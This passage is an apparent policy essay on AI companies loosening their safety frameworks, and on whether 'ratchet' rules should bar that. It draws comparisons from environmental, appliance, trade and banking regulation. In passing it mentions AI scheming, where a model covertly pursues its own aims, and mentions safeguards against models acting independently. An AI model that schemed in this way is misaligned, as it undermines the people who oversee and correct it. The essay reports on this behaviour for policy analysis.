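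The grades don't closely reflect the changes. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, although in between it ended its promise to pause. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades without publishing the individual ones. The institute's evidence about frameworks also came partly from SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

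The Future of Life Institute describes its index as a way to put reputational pressure on companies, and in early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Axios pointed out that several of the index's reviewers are known for their concerns about advanced AI. These are reasons for caution about the grades. The claim that companies have loosened their promises to pause calls for less caution, because readers can check it against the companies' frameworks.

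Mistral, which came last, was the only company whose reply Axios published. It argued that the index penalises developers that let anyone download their models, since customers can add their own safety controls. Mistral has no safety framework, so its reply does not address the charge that companies have loosened theirs. Of the four companies accused, Anthropic has given the fullest public defence, its collective action argument against pausing alone.

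### The Midas Project's monitor

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs the Watchtower website, which logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced edits. As Zhu points out, Watchtower does not calculate a rate or test how consistently it classifies cases, so it cannot show what is typical. But it also tracks whether companies keep their commitments, which readers cannot learn by comparing two versions of a policy.

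In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the project, Gallagher distinguishes between companies that change their rules, those that evade them and those that ignore them. The main example of ignoring a rule is xAI's 50 per cent limit on dishonesty in the MASK benchmark. According to Gallagher, a week after publishing the framework that contained the limit, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. xAI then deleted the limit in June 2026.

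When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High for cybersecurity, which the Midas Project says should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. If they were right, OpenAI narrowed the commitment by reinterpreting it rather than editing it, and neither a changelog nor a redline would have shown the change.

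The Midas Project campaigns for stronger rules, and its choice of cases reflects that. But it gives the companies' explanations alongside its criticisms, so readers can judge such disputes for themselves.

### Listing every material change

Zhu proposes an enumeration duty, which would require a developer that revises its framework to list each material change to a commitment, and the change's direction, in a form that readers could check against the text. California and the EU already require companies to explain their revisions, but they can do so in general terms. Zhu found no improvement after California's law took effect in January 2026. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three earlier revisions and 67 per cent for the five later ones, but eight cases are too few to show what effect the law had.

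If companies had to list every change and its direction, Microsoft could not have written only that it was "adjusting the update cadence". It would have had to write something like "Framework reviews: at least every twelve months, previously every six. Weaker." OpenAI, whose 2025 changelog had twelve items, would have had to list 42 changes.

A redline is easier to produce and harder to manipulate, because software can mark every difference between two files. Zhu suggests that publishing one would satisfy the duty "mechanically". But a redline doesn't show which edits matter or whether they strengthen or weaken the commitments, and the duty as Zhu defines it requires companies to disclose that direction.

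Anthropic's redline for version 3.1, for example, contains fifteen marked passages. Six are editorial, such as a new date and version number, and the other nine produce five material changes. Readers have to work out which passages belong together and what difference each one makes. Nothing Anthropic published shows whether two of the five changes tighten or loosen its commitments. One concerns how it uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, and the other which internal models those reports must cover.

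That was a small revision. Anthropic did not publish a redline of version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite, and one would probably have marked almost every line. Requiring both a list of changes and a redline would therefore make sense. The list would explain the changes, and readers could check the redline for anything the list left out.

Developers would still decide which changes were material and how to describe them. Some changes weaken a commitment in one respect and strengthen it in another, as Anthropic's revision of its novel weapons threshold did. A single label of "weaker" or "stronger" would hide half of such a change, so the entry would need to describe both effects. Developers would also have to keep old versions online, which Anthropic has not done for its compliance framework.

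A duty to list changes would not prevent a developer from loosening its safety commitments. The developer could raise its threshold for biological weapons the day before a release, list the change as "weaker", and still comply fully with the duty.

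## Why restrict changes once a system is covered, and when should a threshold rise?

The argument for restricting changes, and not just requiring developers to disclose them, has four steps:

1. A safety commitment protects people mainly when it is costly to keep, because a developer would take most cheap precautions anyway.
2. The cost arrives when a model becomes a covered system and the developer has to pay for safeguards or delay a release.
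3. The developer therefore has the most reason to loosen the commitment just as it starts to matter.
4. If the developer is free to loosen it at that point, the commitment protects people very little, and nobody who understands this will rely on it.

If this is right, a commitment is worth much more when the developer that made it cannot loosen it for a covered system. AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar point after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes him as saying that the whole point of a commitment is being able to rely on it "when the environment is not favourable".

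Promises that a company can withdraw are slightly more useful than the argument implies. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's old policy led to modestly stronger safeguards and prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. The argument also doesn't settle whether developers loosen their commitments for good or bad reasons, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

### Time inconsistency and self-binding

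Economists call the problem in the third step time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best option when someone makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though nobody's aims have changed.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. If people knew that the government would never build dams there, they would live somewhere else. But once the houses exist, the government's best option is to protect them. People can predict this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the dams.

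When the government in this example decides about the dams, it considers all the future effects, but it can no longer influence the decision to build the houses. In the general version, people make a decision, x₁, based partly on what they expect a later policy, π₂, to be. The best plan takes the effect of π₂ on x₁ into account. A government that waits until later to choose π₂ treats x₁ as fixed and ignores that effect. It will choose the same policy as the best plan only if π₂ has no effect on x₁, or if x₁ makes no difference to the overall outcome. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) notes that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't depend on a conflict of interest.

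Kydland and Prescott were writing about governments, but something similar could happen inside an AI company. Suppose a framework requires a filter before a dangerous model goes on sale. If the engineers expect the company to raise the threshold whenever the filter is late, they will work on other things first. The model will then be ready before the filter, and raising the threshold will look more sensible than an expensive delay. If the engineers had known that the company could not raise the threshold, they might have finished the filter on time.

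In other cases people's wishes do change. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes asking for a hotel room without a television because he would rather not watch the late film but knows he will want to later. He would even pay extra for the room. This is self-binding, which means removing an option now to stop yourself from choosing it later.

The best-known example of self-binding is Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster (2000) points out in *Ulysses Unbound* that he also put wax in the rowers' ears. Elster once treated constitutions as a form of self-binding, but he came to think that people in politics mostly try to bind others. Both points apply to AI developers. A company that can rewrite its own framework can release itself from its commitments, so an effective ratchet rule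 needs someone else to enforce it. A company that campaigns for such a rule may also be hoping that it will slow down a competitor.

In an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew knew whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the order or the one who begged to be untied. Schelling thinks bystanders usually side with the earlier self who asked for help. But he admits he is not impartial about people who can't get out of bed, because he writes only when he is awake.

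The comparison with Ulysses is weakest where a developer has learned something since making its commitment. The Sirens' song clouded his judgement and taught him nothing about the rocks, whereas a developer in 2026 has tested models that it could only speculate about in 2023. The developer is under more pressure than it was then, but it also knows more. Self-binding is a good reason to block changes made under that pressure, but not changes justified by what the developer has learned.

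### Reliance, self-judgement and irreversible harm

People may have acted on a promise before the developer withdraws it. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that many people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause and made career decisions because of it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what and who had made plans as a result.

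Mowshowitz's article includes several accounts of how Anthropic described and used its safety policy. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to abandon it. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, conceded that he and his colleagues had made the commitments sound firmer than they should have, and that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who were worried about safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh also claimed that Anthropic had used its promises to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas disagreed, saying that the company had hoped to make such regulation more likely.

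This evidence is a handful of recollections, and the policy always allowed for revisions. Reliance is also a better argument for advance notice than for a ban. Someone who took a job because of a promise can look for another one if the company gives them time. But even with notice, a legislature that held off on regulating can't recover the years it lost.

A developer that can loosen its own commitments has a conflict of interest. It decides whether its model is dangerous, whether the threshold makes sense and whether the safeguards are good enough, and it receives the revenue if the model is released. Most of the people who would be harmed by an attack using the model have no say in these decisions.

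Every threshold has flaws, and even an honest developer that starts looking for them when a release is at stake will find some. It is unlikely to search as hard for reasons the threshold should have been lower.

Finally, some of the harm from a mistaken change may be permanent. Schelling observes that we expect bystanders to stop a drunk person from any "momentous and irreversible action", such as giving away all their money, because the person can still do it the next day if they were serious. Similarly, a developer that keeps a threshold it should have raised can still release the model a few months later, but raising a threshold by mistake may contribute to an attack that kills people.

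This argument is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restore a filter within hours, although it can't undo what users learned in the meantime. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example if the model would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner.

### When does loosening pay?

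A simple calculation shows how disclosure and a ban might each change a developer's behaviour. Suppose that a developer cares only about money and will loosen a commitment if

saving > chance of exposure × cost if exposed

Say that the developer would save $40 million by avoiding a delay. If outsiders noticed a silent revision, it would lose $100 million in customers, staff and goodwill, and there is a 30 per cent chance that they would notice. The expected cost is $30 million, so the developer loosens the commitment. The table compares this with what happens under a duty to disclose and under a ban (all the figures are invented):

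| Situation | Chance of exposure | Cost if exposed | Expected cost | Does the developer loosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent revision, no rule | 30% | $100m | $30m | Yes |
| Duty to disclose, angry public | 100% | $100m | $100m | No |
| Duty to disclose, forgiving public | 100% | $35m | $35m | Yes |
| Ban with a $50m fine | 30% | $150m | $45m | No |
| Same ban, but a breach that is harder to spot | 10% | $150m | $15m | Yes |

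Disclosure makes exposure certain, but it may also make exposure less damaging to the company, because people are usually less angry about a change that a company admits to. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing that it would not keep its promises. He thought it should still face consequences for breaking them, but expected that it would not. If he is right, Anthropic was closer to the third row than to the second.

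Disclosure also deters a developer less when loosening a commitment would save it more money. If the delay would cost $400 million, even an angry public would not stop the developer. Disclosure is therefore likely to work worst for the most valuable models, which may also be the most dangerous.

Under a ban, the developer can loosen the commitment only by breaking the rule in secret. To deter that, the cost of exposure has to exceed the saving divided by the chance of exposure. For a $40 million saving and a 10 per cent chance, that is $400 million, so the fine would have to be at least $300 million on top of the lost goodwill. The developer would probably leave the threshold alone and use an easier test, or decide on thin evidence that it could rule the capability out. A ban without inspections might therefore only make loosening harder to see.

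The calculation leaves out staff who care about safety for its own sake and might refuse to go along with a profitable change. It also counts every change as bad. A justified correction saves the same $40 million as an unjustified change, and a ban would block both.

### The case for letting developers change their minds

Developers wrote the first thresholds with very little evidence. When OpenAI published the beta version of its framework in December 2023, the latest publicly available model was GPT-4. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) notes that OpenAI's later models showed dangerous abilities that the framework did not cover, such as scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. He also reports the criticism that reasonable people could disagree about what counted as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Thomas concluded from Anthropic's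 experience that it was "extremely hard" to specify sensible thresholds years in advance. He thinks one purpose of a voluntary policy is to discover this difficulty before legislators write mistaken thresholds into law.

Even if a developer has identified the right danger, it may have chosen a poor test for it. Suppose a framework requires a filter for any model that scores 50 per cent or more on a biology exam. Researchers later find that models scoring 70 per cent help novices no more than a search engine does, because the exam mostly tests memorised facts. If the developer can't raise the threshold, it has to put the filter on models that add no danger. The filter costs money to run and sometimes blocks legitimate biologists.

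The larger harm may come from the work that the developer neglects. A company has a limited number of good security engineers, and if they spend six months meeting a requirement that everyone knows is pointless, they are not fixing more serious problems. Thomas thinks strict thresholds with strict consequences had this effect, leading to the wrong priorities and distorting people's judgement. Employees who think a rule is silly may also do just enough to satisfy its wording, and might start to treat other safety rules the same way.

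A developer that binds itself alone may fall behind competitors that take fewer precautions. This risk was Anthropic's main reason for ending its promise to pause. A ratchet rule makes the risk worse because the developer can't loosen its commitments if its competitors turn out to be less careful than it expected.

Strict rules also affect what developers are willing to write. Suppose a company thinks the right score for its threshold is between 50 and 70. If it can raise the number later, it risks little by starting at 50. Otherwise, it will probably start at 70 or write "a very high score", and a model that scores 60 may never get a filter. A company without a framework might decide not to publish one. And if coverage can't be undone, the people who decide whether a model is covered will be under more pressure to say that it isn't.

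### Weighing the two sides

Some of these objections apply to a ban on all loosening but not to a ratchet rule that protects only covered systems. Under the narrower rule, a developer can raise a threshold until one of its models reaches it. OpenAI published version 2 of its framework sixteen months before announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and could have corrected a mistaken threshold during that time. Pistillo's example of scheming is not an objection to a ratchet rule either, because a developer could still add a missing danger to its framework.

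The best evidence about a threshold often arrives only when a model reaches it, which is an argument for flexibility. But the developer can usually use that evidence to show that the model is not covered, without changing the threshold. This does not work when a framework defines the threshold as a test score, as in the biology exam example. The developer would then have to raise the threshold or hold back a harmless model.

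The objection about competitors applies to promises that one company makes alone. A law that applied the same ratchet to every developer in a country would remove most of the disadvantage, though not the part that comes from developers abroad. A company that pauses alone may also achieve more than the objection assumes. GovAI thinks a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious and could have led to action on the collective problem, though it had always considered such a pause unlikely.

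Habryka's position falls between the two sides. He thinks that Anthropic's old policy was unworkable and that the company was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking its promise. On this view, developers should be able to loosen a commitment, but the penalty should be large enough that they do so only with a very good reason. But the richest companies can bear a penalty most easily, and they may have the most to gain from loosening their commitments.

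The worry about vague and high thresholds is harder to answer. The narrower rule gives developers less reason to write them, because it leaves some freedom to revise, but a company that expects its next model to reach a threshold soon would still want to set it high. The obvious remedy is for someone else to set the thresholds, or at least a minimum standard for them. Pistillo proposes that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization list the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something catastrophic, and that developers use this list in their frameworks. Developers would then also judge their own case less. However, experts take time to agree, and a list that is out of date when it appears would have the same flaws as the early thresholds.

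How strict a rule should be depends partly on how often developers raise thresholds for bad reasons. Suppose that blocking a justified change costs $40 million in delay, while allowing an unjustified one does an expected $200 million of harm to the public. If a fraction *e* of proposed changes are unjustified, banning all changes does less damage than allowing them all when 200*e* is greater than 40(1 − *e*), or when *e* is more than one in six. If the possible harm is a catastrophe, an even smaller fraction would justify a ban.

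Nobody knows the real fraction. Zhu found that about three-quarters of changes to existing commitments loosened them. Corrections of random errors should run in both directions, so this is some evidence that developers are doing more than correcting such errors. But developers may have deliberately erred on the side of caution in their early commitments, as Anthropic did when it designed its weapons threshold to trigger early. In that case, most honest corrections would also loosen the commitments.

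### Telling a correction from an escape

A rule does not have to choose between blocking every change and allowing all of them if outsiders can tell which ones are justified. Five questions help. The table applies them to model N, which scored 62 on a test with a threshold of 50, when its developer wants to raise the threshold to 70:

| Question | Points to a correction | Points to an escape |
|---|---|---|
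| What is the evidence? | Trials with several other models | N's own results |
| When did the developer propose the change? | Before it tested N | After N scored 62 |
| Who gains? | No product is waiting for the change | The developer can start selling N |
| What replaces the lost protection? | A better test for the same danger | Nothing |
| Would the same reason ever justify tightening? | Yes, and the developer has applied it that way | No, it only works in one direction |

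Evidence from other models matters because a developer that has already seen N's score can choose a new threshold to fit it. Ideally, outside researchers should produce this evidence, or at least be able to check it. The developer can still use N's own results to argue that N is harmless, but those results are a poor basis for a threshold that will apply to every later model.

Timing is the easiest of these to check if the developer publishes dates, but a late change may still be honest. One way to test the developer's sincerity is to ask whether it would apply the new threshold only to later models and keep N under the old one. A developer that mainly wants an accurate threshold loses little by agreeing.

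Competitors may support a developer's higher threshold because they want to raise their own, so their agreement is weak evidence that the change is right. Support from people who would bear the risk, or who have criticised the developer before, is stronger evidence.

A replacement has to cover the same danger. If the developer raises the exam threshold to 70 but starts running trials with novices on every model that scores above 50, it may well catch more dangerous models than before. A promise to publish more reports is useful but wouldn't be an adequate replacement, because it doesn't stop anyone from building a weapon.

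The last question in the table is useful against arguments that sound neutral. Suppose the developer says that the exam is unreliable and that scores can be wrong by 15 points in either direction, so N's true score might be 47, below the threshold. But a model that scored 45 might have a true score of 60, so the same argument would require safeguards for some models that had passed as safe. A developer that mentions the error only when it helps N is using it as an excuse.

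A competitor clause would be more convincing if it also required the company to strengthen its safeguards when a competitor did better. GovAI reports that Anthropic made such a promise in version 3.0. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's protections are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided that the cost is similar.

Real changes rarely pass or fail on every question. Anthropic's decision to relax its security standard on insiders in May 2025 does well on evidence, because the company did not rely on test results from Claude Opus 4. Its reasoning would also justify stricter rules on jailbreaks. The decision does less well on replacement, because Anthropic's earlier plan for insider threats was not binding, and worst on timing. When Anthropic launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it anticipated that it might soon have to apply the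 stricter protections. If it had proposed the change then, people would have had time to object and less reason to suspect that it was loosening the standard because Opus 4 was about to be subject to it.

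## What do rules against backsliding in other fields show?

Legislators and treaty negotiators have written ratchet rules for water pollution, household appliances and foreign investment. The appliance rule is the most useful comparison for AI because the agency it binds has tried more than once to escape it. US bank supervision is a good contrast because it has no ratchet and Congress loosened it five years before a large bank failed.

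| Case | What the rule protects | When the lock attaches | Exceptions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pollution permits | Limits on what a plant may discharge | When the agency issues the permit | Six, above a fixed floor | The federal or state permit agency |
| Appliance standards | Minimum energy efficiency | When the regulator publishes the standard | None | The Department of Energy, subject to the courts |
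| Trade ratchet clauses | Foreign firms' access to a market | When a government opens the market further | Sectors listed in a separate annex | The government, subject to arbitration |
| Bank supervision | Nothing | Never | Not applicable | Congress and the Federal Reserve |

### Water pollution permits

In the United States, a factory or sewage works needs a permit to discharge waste into a river. The permit limits how much of each pollutant the plant may release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or a state agency has to renew it periodically. A plant could ask for a looser limit at every renewal, but section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act, which Congress added in 1987, restricts the agency's power to grant one.

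If a limit was based on the permit writer's judgement, the plant has to keep it even if EPA later publishes a more lenient guideline for the whole industry. If a limit was based on a state standard, such as how clean the river must be, the agency can relax it only under narrow conditions that depend on whether the river already meets its standard. According to EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers’ Manual* (2010), the agency's own regulations extend the restriction on loosening to most other permit conditions, including monitoring.

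The text in the U.S. Code has six exceptions:

| Exception | When it applies |
|---|---|
| The plant has changed | Material and substantial alterations since the permit justify a looser limit |
| New information | It would have justified a looser limit at the time; revised regulations, guidance and test methods don't count |
| Mistake | The official made a technical mistake or misread the law when setting a limit by judgement |
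| Outside events | The plant had no control over them and has no reasonable remedy |
| Separate permission | The plant has obtained a modification under one of several other sections of the Act |
| Equipment that falls short | The plant installed the required equipment and ran it properly but still missed the limit |

Several of these restrict how much the agency can loosen a limit. For example, a plant whose equipment falls short can get a new limit no looser than the level it actually achieved. Under all six, the new limit can't be looser than the current national guidelines or cause the river to violate its quality standard.

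In an example from EPA's manual, a factory has a limit of 60 milligrams of suspended solids per litre but discharges 100, and it asks the agency to raise the limit to match. The river is dirtier than its standard allows, but new modelling shows that the river would meet the standard if the factory discharged 75. The agency may raise the limit to 75 but not to 100, even though 100 would satisfy the guidelines for the industry. The new evidence justifies the increase to 75, and the factory's history of exceeding its limit doesn't justify a larger one.

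The exclusion of revised regulations and test methods stops a regulator from loosening its rules and then citing the looser rules as grounds for loosening a permit. In another of EPA's examples, a state relaxes its standard for faecal bacteria, and a sewage works that has been violating the old standard asks for a limit to match the new one. The agency has to refuse, because the river is still too dirty and the relaxed standard does not count as new information.

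The agency can still replace one kind of limit with another. For example, a plant with a limit on the overall toxicity of its waste may find that a single chemical is responsible. If the plant can show that a limit on that chemical would protect the river equally well, the agency may be able to drop the toxicity limit. EPA suggests that the official consider continuing the toxicity tests anyway, in case something else in the waste is harmful.

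Congress has not amended section 402(o) since 1987, but the section doesn't protect a limit that was unlawful from the start. In March 2025, the Supreme Court ruled that EPA cannot put "end-result" requirements in permits, as JD Supra's *Supreme Court Strikes Down “End-Result” Requirements in NPDES Permits* reports. Such requirements make a discharger responsible for the state of the river and not just for what it releases. An Oregon court has since held that removing them is not backsliding, according to JD Supra's *Oregon Court of Appeals Confirms Removal of Receiving Water Limits*.

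### Appliance efficiency standards

The US Department of Energy (DOE) sets minimum efficiency standards for more than 60 categories of appliances and equipment. Congress told DOE to start with nine products, but by 1983 DOE had decided that none of them needed a standard. Opponents challenged eight of those decisions, and a court found that the evidence did not support them. Environmentalists and manufacturers then negotiated a compromise, which Congress passed in 1987. The new law set the first standards and required DOE to review them on a schedule. Manufacturers got one set of national rules in place of a growing patchwork of state ones.

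The same law contains the ratchet, now 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1). DOE may not prescribe any amended standard that "decreases the minimum required energy efficiency" of a product or increases the maximum energy it may use. Unlike the water law, this provision has no exception for mistakes or new information. It also does not specify at what point DOE can no longer weaken a new standard.

#### Thirteen or twelve

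That omission led to a lawsuit over air conditioners. Their efficiency rating, called SEER, is the cooling a unit delivers over a season divided by the electricity it uses, so a unit rated 13 needs about 8 per cent less electricity than one rated 12 to deliver the same cooling. Congress had set the minimum at about 10. On 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush became president, DOE published a rule prepared by the previous administration that raised the minimum to 13. The new administration postponed the rule, then suspended it indefinitely, and in May 2002 replaced it with a minimum of 12.

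Everyone agreed that DOE could not weaken a standard once the ratchet applied to it. They disagreed about when that was, and there were four candidates:

- 22 January 2001, when DOE published the rule
- 21 February 2001, the original "effective date", when the rule would formally amend the code of regulations
- the end of any reconsideration that DOE had begun in time
- 23 January 2006, when manufacturers had to comply

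DOE argued that the ban on backsliding applied only once the rule had taken effect and DOE had finished reconsidering it. Since DOE had suspended the effective date and was still reconsidering the rule, it concluded that it could choose 12.

In the Second Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), the judges held that the ratchet starts when DOE publishes a standard. They reasoned that Congress's deadlines for publishing standards would make little sense if DOE could publish a standard on time and then withdraw it. They also rejected starting the ratchet at the compliance date, which DOE had not argued for. The law required DOE to review some standards before manufacturers had to comply with them, so a ratchet that started at compliance would have let DOE cancel a seven-year-old standard before it applied to anyone.

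The Second Circuit objected to DOE's reading mainly because it gave DOE control over both events that would start the ratchet. DOE could avoid the ratchet indefinitely by suspending each new standard or repeatedly reconsidering it. The court refused to let an agency control a provision that Congress had written to limit that agency's discretion.

DOE would have lost even under its own reading, because its postponement of the effective date was invalid. It had postponed the date without asking for public comment, arguing that the date was only weeks away and it needed time to think. The judges called this "an emergency of DOE's own making". Without a valid postponement, the ratchet would have applied from 21 February 2001 anyway.

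DOE and the manufacturers decided not to appeal, and BuildingGreen's *Air-Conditioner SEER 13 Standard Now Final* (2004) reported that the standard would take effect in January 2006 as planned. Manufacturers could still ask a court to strike down the original standard, as their trade association had already done, but they had to persuade a judge instead of the agency.

#### The attempts of 2025 and 2026

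In May 2025, DOE announced that it would eliminate or reduce 47 regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026) counts 24 actions on energy and water efficiency standards among them. Of these, 21 were proposals, one was a request for information, and two were final rules that have since taken effect and ended regulation of the products they covered.

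DOE gave two main reasons why the ratchet did not prevent this. First, it said the ratchet protects only the standards Congress wrote into the statute, not the stricter ones DOE added later. Second, it said the ratchet doesn't apply to products that the statute itself doesn't list as covered. If a court accepts the second argument, DOE can end a standard by removing the whole product from regulation, much as an AI developer can drop a risk category from its framework.

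The first argument would have a much larger effect. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) objects that it would let DOE return lighting to requirements that predate modern bulbs. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the air-conditioner case. If the ratchet protected only the statutory level, DOE would have won, because a rating of 12 was well above the 10 that Congress had set. DOE's best support is a 1987 Senate report, which said the new standards could not be lower than "those established by the legislation". But the statute refers to "any amended standard", and the Second Circuit quoted the Senate report without reading it as DOE now does. Other appeals courts don't have to follow the Second Circuit's ruling, however.

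Beveridge & Diamond's *Coalition of US States and Cities Lays Groundwork for Legal Challenge* reported that states and cities were preparing to oppose the rollback, and that consumer and environmental groups had already challenged narrower ones. The law firm expected that some businesses might defend the rollback, particularly where a standard was so new that they had spent little on complying.

The ratchet binds DOE but not Congress or the courts, where opponents of the standards have had more success. In 2025 Congress passed three resolutions revoking stricter standards for gas water heaters, walk-in freezers and commercial refrigerators. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld a challenge by several states to the 2024 standards for stoves and cooktops.

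The government can also help a challenger win. The gas industry sued over DOE's 2023 standards for furnaces and commercial water heaters, and an appeals court upheld the standards in November 2025. In April 2026, the government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that they now agreed with part of the industry's case. The Supreme Court then cancelled the ruling and told the appeals court to reconsider the case (Mann, 2026). DOE could not have weakened those standards by issuing a new rule, but it may get the same result by no longer defending them. A government can have an honest reason for changing its position, and the appeals court still has to decide the case for itself.

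Another gap arises when the rule against backsliding takes effect only at publication. DOE officials under President Biden had signed a standard for electric motors and released it to the public, but it had not appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, when the administration changed. DOE did not go ahead with it, although manufacturers and utilities supported it. An efficiency advocate quoted by Utility Dive asked, "When is a rule final?" If a rule is final only once published, an agency that has second thoughts can avoid being bound by not publishing it.

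DOE can also make it harder to tighten standards in future, since a ratchet can stop a regulator from loosening standards but can't make it tighten them. In July 2026 DOE proposed that a new standard would normally have to cut a product's energy use by at least 10 per cent over 30 years, or else save a very large amount of energy nationally. DOE said in *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) that the proposal would preserve consumer choice and lower costs. It had adopted a different minimum in 2020 and dropped it without using it. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the 2020 version would have stopped 14 of the 26 standards from 2013 to 2017, though those 14 accounted for only 8 per cent of the energy saved.

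DOE has a reasonable complaint about the ratchet. When it sets a standard, it has to predict what people will buy, how they will use it and what it will cost to make, and some of those predictions will be wrong. If a standard turns out to cost more than it saves, DOE has no power to correct it. One option the Congressional Research Service gives Congress is to let DOE consider revoking a standard during its regular reviews. With that power, though, DOE could also revoke standards that work well.

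### Ratchet clauses in trade agreements

In a trade agreement, a ratchet clause locks in liberalisation. Each government lists its existing laws that restrict foreign firms and promises not to make them more restrictive. If it later relaxes one, even voluntarily, the relaxed version becomes the new limit on how restrictive that law can be.

The European Commission's *Ratchet clause* gives the example of a country that promises to allow 30 per cent foreign ownership of domestic companies and later decides to allow 40. The country then can't go back to 30. The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 had a similar rule, which allowed a government to amend a listed restriction if the new version was no less open than the restriction "as it existed immediately before the amendment".

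Those words make it a ratchet. Under a weaker type of clause, known as a standstill, a new measure is compared with the law on the day the agreement began. Suppose the country with a limit of 40 per cent wants to reduce it to 35. A standstill would allow this, because 35 is still above the original 30, but a ratchet would not. DOE's argument about statutory levels would in effect turn the appliance ratchet into a standstill, with the efficiency levels set by Congress as the permanent baseline.

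Most of the flexibility comes from the lists. A government can put sensitive sectors, such as health care or education, in a separate annex where it keeps the right to introduce new restrictions. It has to do this during the negotiations, before it knows which policies it will regret. If it breaks the ratchet clause, the other government can take it to arbitration.

Critics argue that these clauses discourage experiments. A government might want to open its railways to foreign operators for a few years to see whether service improves. If it doesn't, a ratchet might force the government to leave the market open or pay to close it, so a cautious government may never run the trial. Supporters reply that foreign firms won't invest in trains and depots if the government can close the market again as soon as they have paid for them. Both effects are plausible, but the first is harder to measure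 because there is no record of trials that never took place.

A ratchet could discourage AI developers from setting strict thresholds in the same way, and the problem is probably more serious for them than for trading partners. A government that signs a trade agreement gets access to the other country's market, while a developer that voluntarily publishes a strict threshold gets little beyond goodwill.

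### Bank supervision without a ratchet

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion. It let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to keep for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve relaxed several of them.

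Silicon Valley Bank shows how raising a threshold can benefit a company that is about to reach it. The bank had about $40 billion in assets in 2015, when its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked senators to raise the $50 billion threshold. Its assets had just passed $50 billion when Congress raised the threshold. By the end of 2021 it had more than $200 billion, and in March 2023 it collapsed after customers tried to withdraw most of their deposits within two days.

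The company's interest in the change does not prove that the change was wrong. Barney Frank, who had co-written the original law, also thought that $50 billion was too low, because it covered regional banks that posed little danger to the wider economy. (He had by then joined the board of another regional bank, Signature, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank.)

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in April 2023. He put much of the blame on the bank's managers, who had not prepared for rising interest rates, and on supervisors who found problems but did not make the bank fix them. But he also concluded that loosening the rules had impeded supervision by "reducing standards, increasing complexity, and promoting a less assertive supervisory approach". The review estimated that under the earlier rules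 the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17 per cent short the following February. It would have had to deal with the shortfall before the run began.

Barr claimed only that stricter rules would probably have made the bank more resilient, not that they would have saved it. Randal Quarles, who held Barr's post when the Federal Reserve relaxed the rules, denied that the changes were to blame. Michelle Bowman, another governor, thought bad management and poor supervision explained the failure better than the rules did.

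The details partly support the critics. The bank lost money mainly on long-term government-backed bonds, many of which count as liquid assets, so a requirement to hold more liquid assets would not have prevented those losses. The liquidity rules are designed for a month of heavy withdrawals, but customers took out $42 billion in a single day. The Federal Reserve's main 2022 stress test used a scenario of deep recession and low interest rates, so passing it would have shown little about the effects of a sharp rise in rates.

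Their case is weaker on supervision. Staff told the review that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one. If that is right, part of the loosening happened without any change to a published rule, and a ratchet on the $50 billion threshold would not have prevented it.

A narrower ratchet would have kept the old standards only for banks that had already crossed the $50 billion threshold. It would have made a difference to Silicon Valley Bank only if the bank counted as covered in 2018. Its assets were barely above $50 billion, so that could have depended on how the rule averaged them over the year. A slightly smaller bank that grew just as fast would have escaped the old standards.

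### Lessons for designing a ratchet

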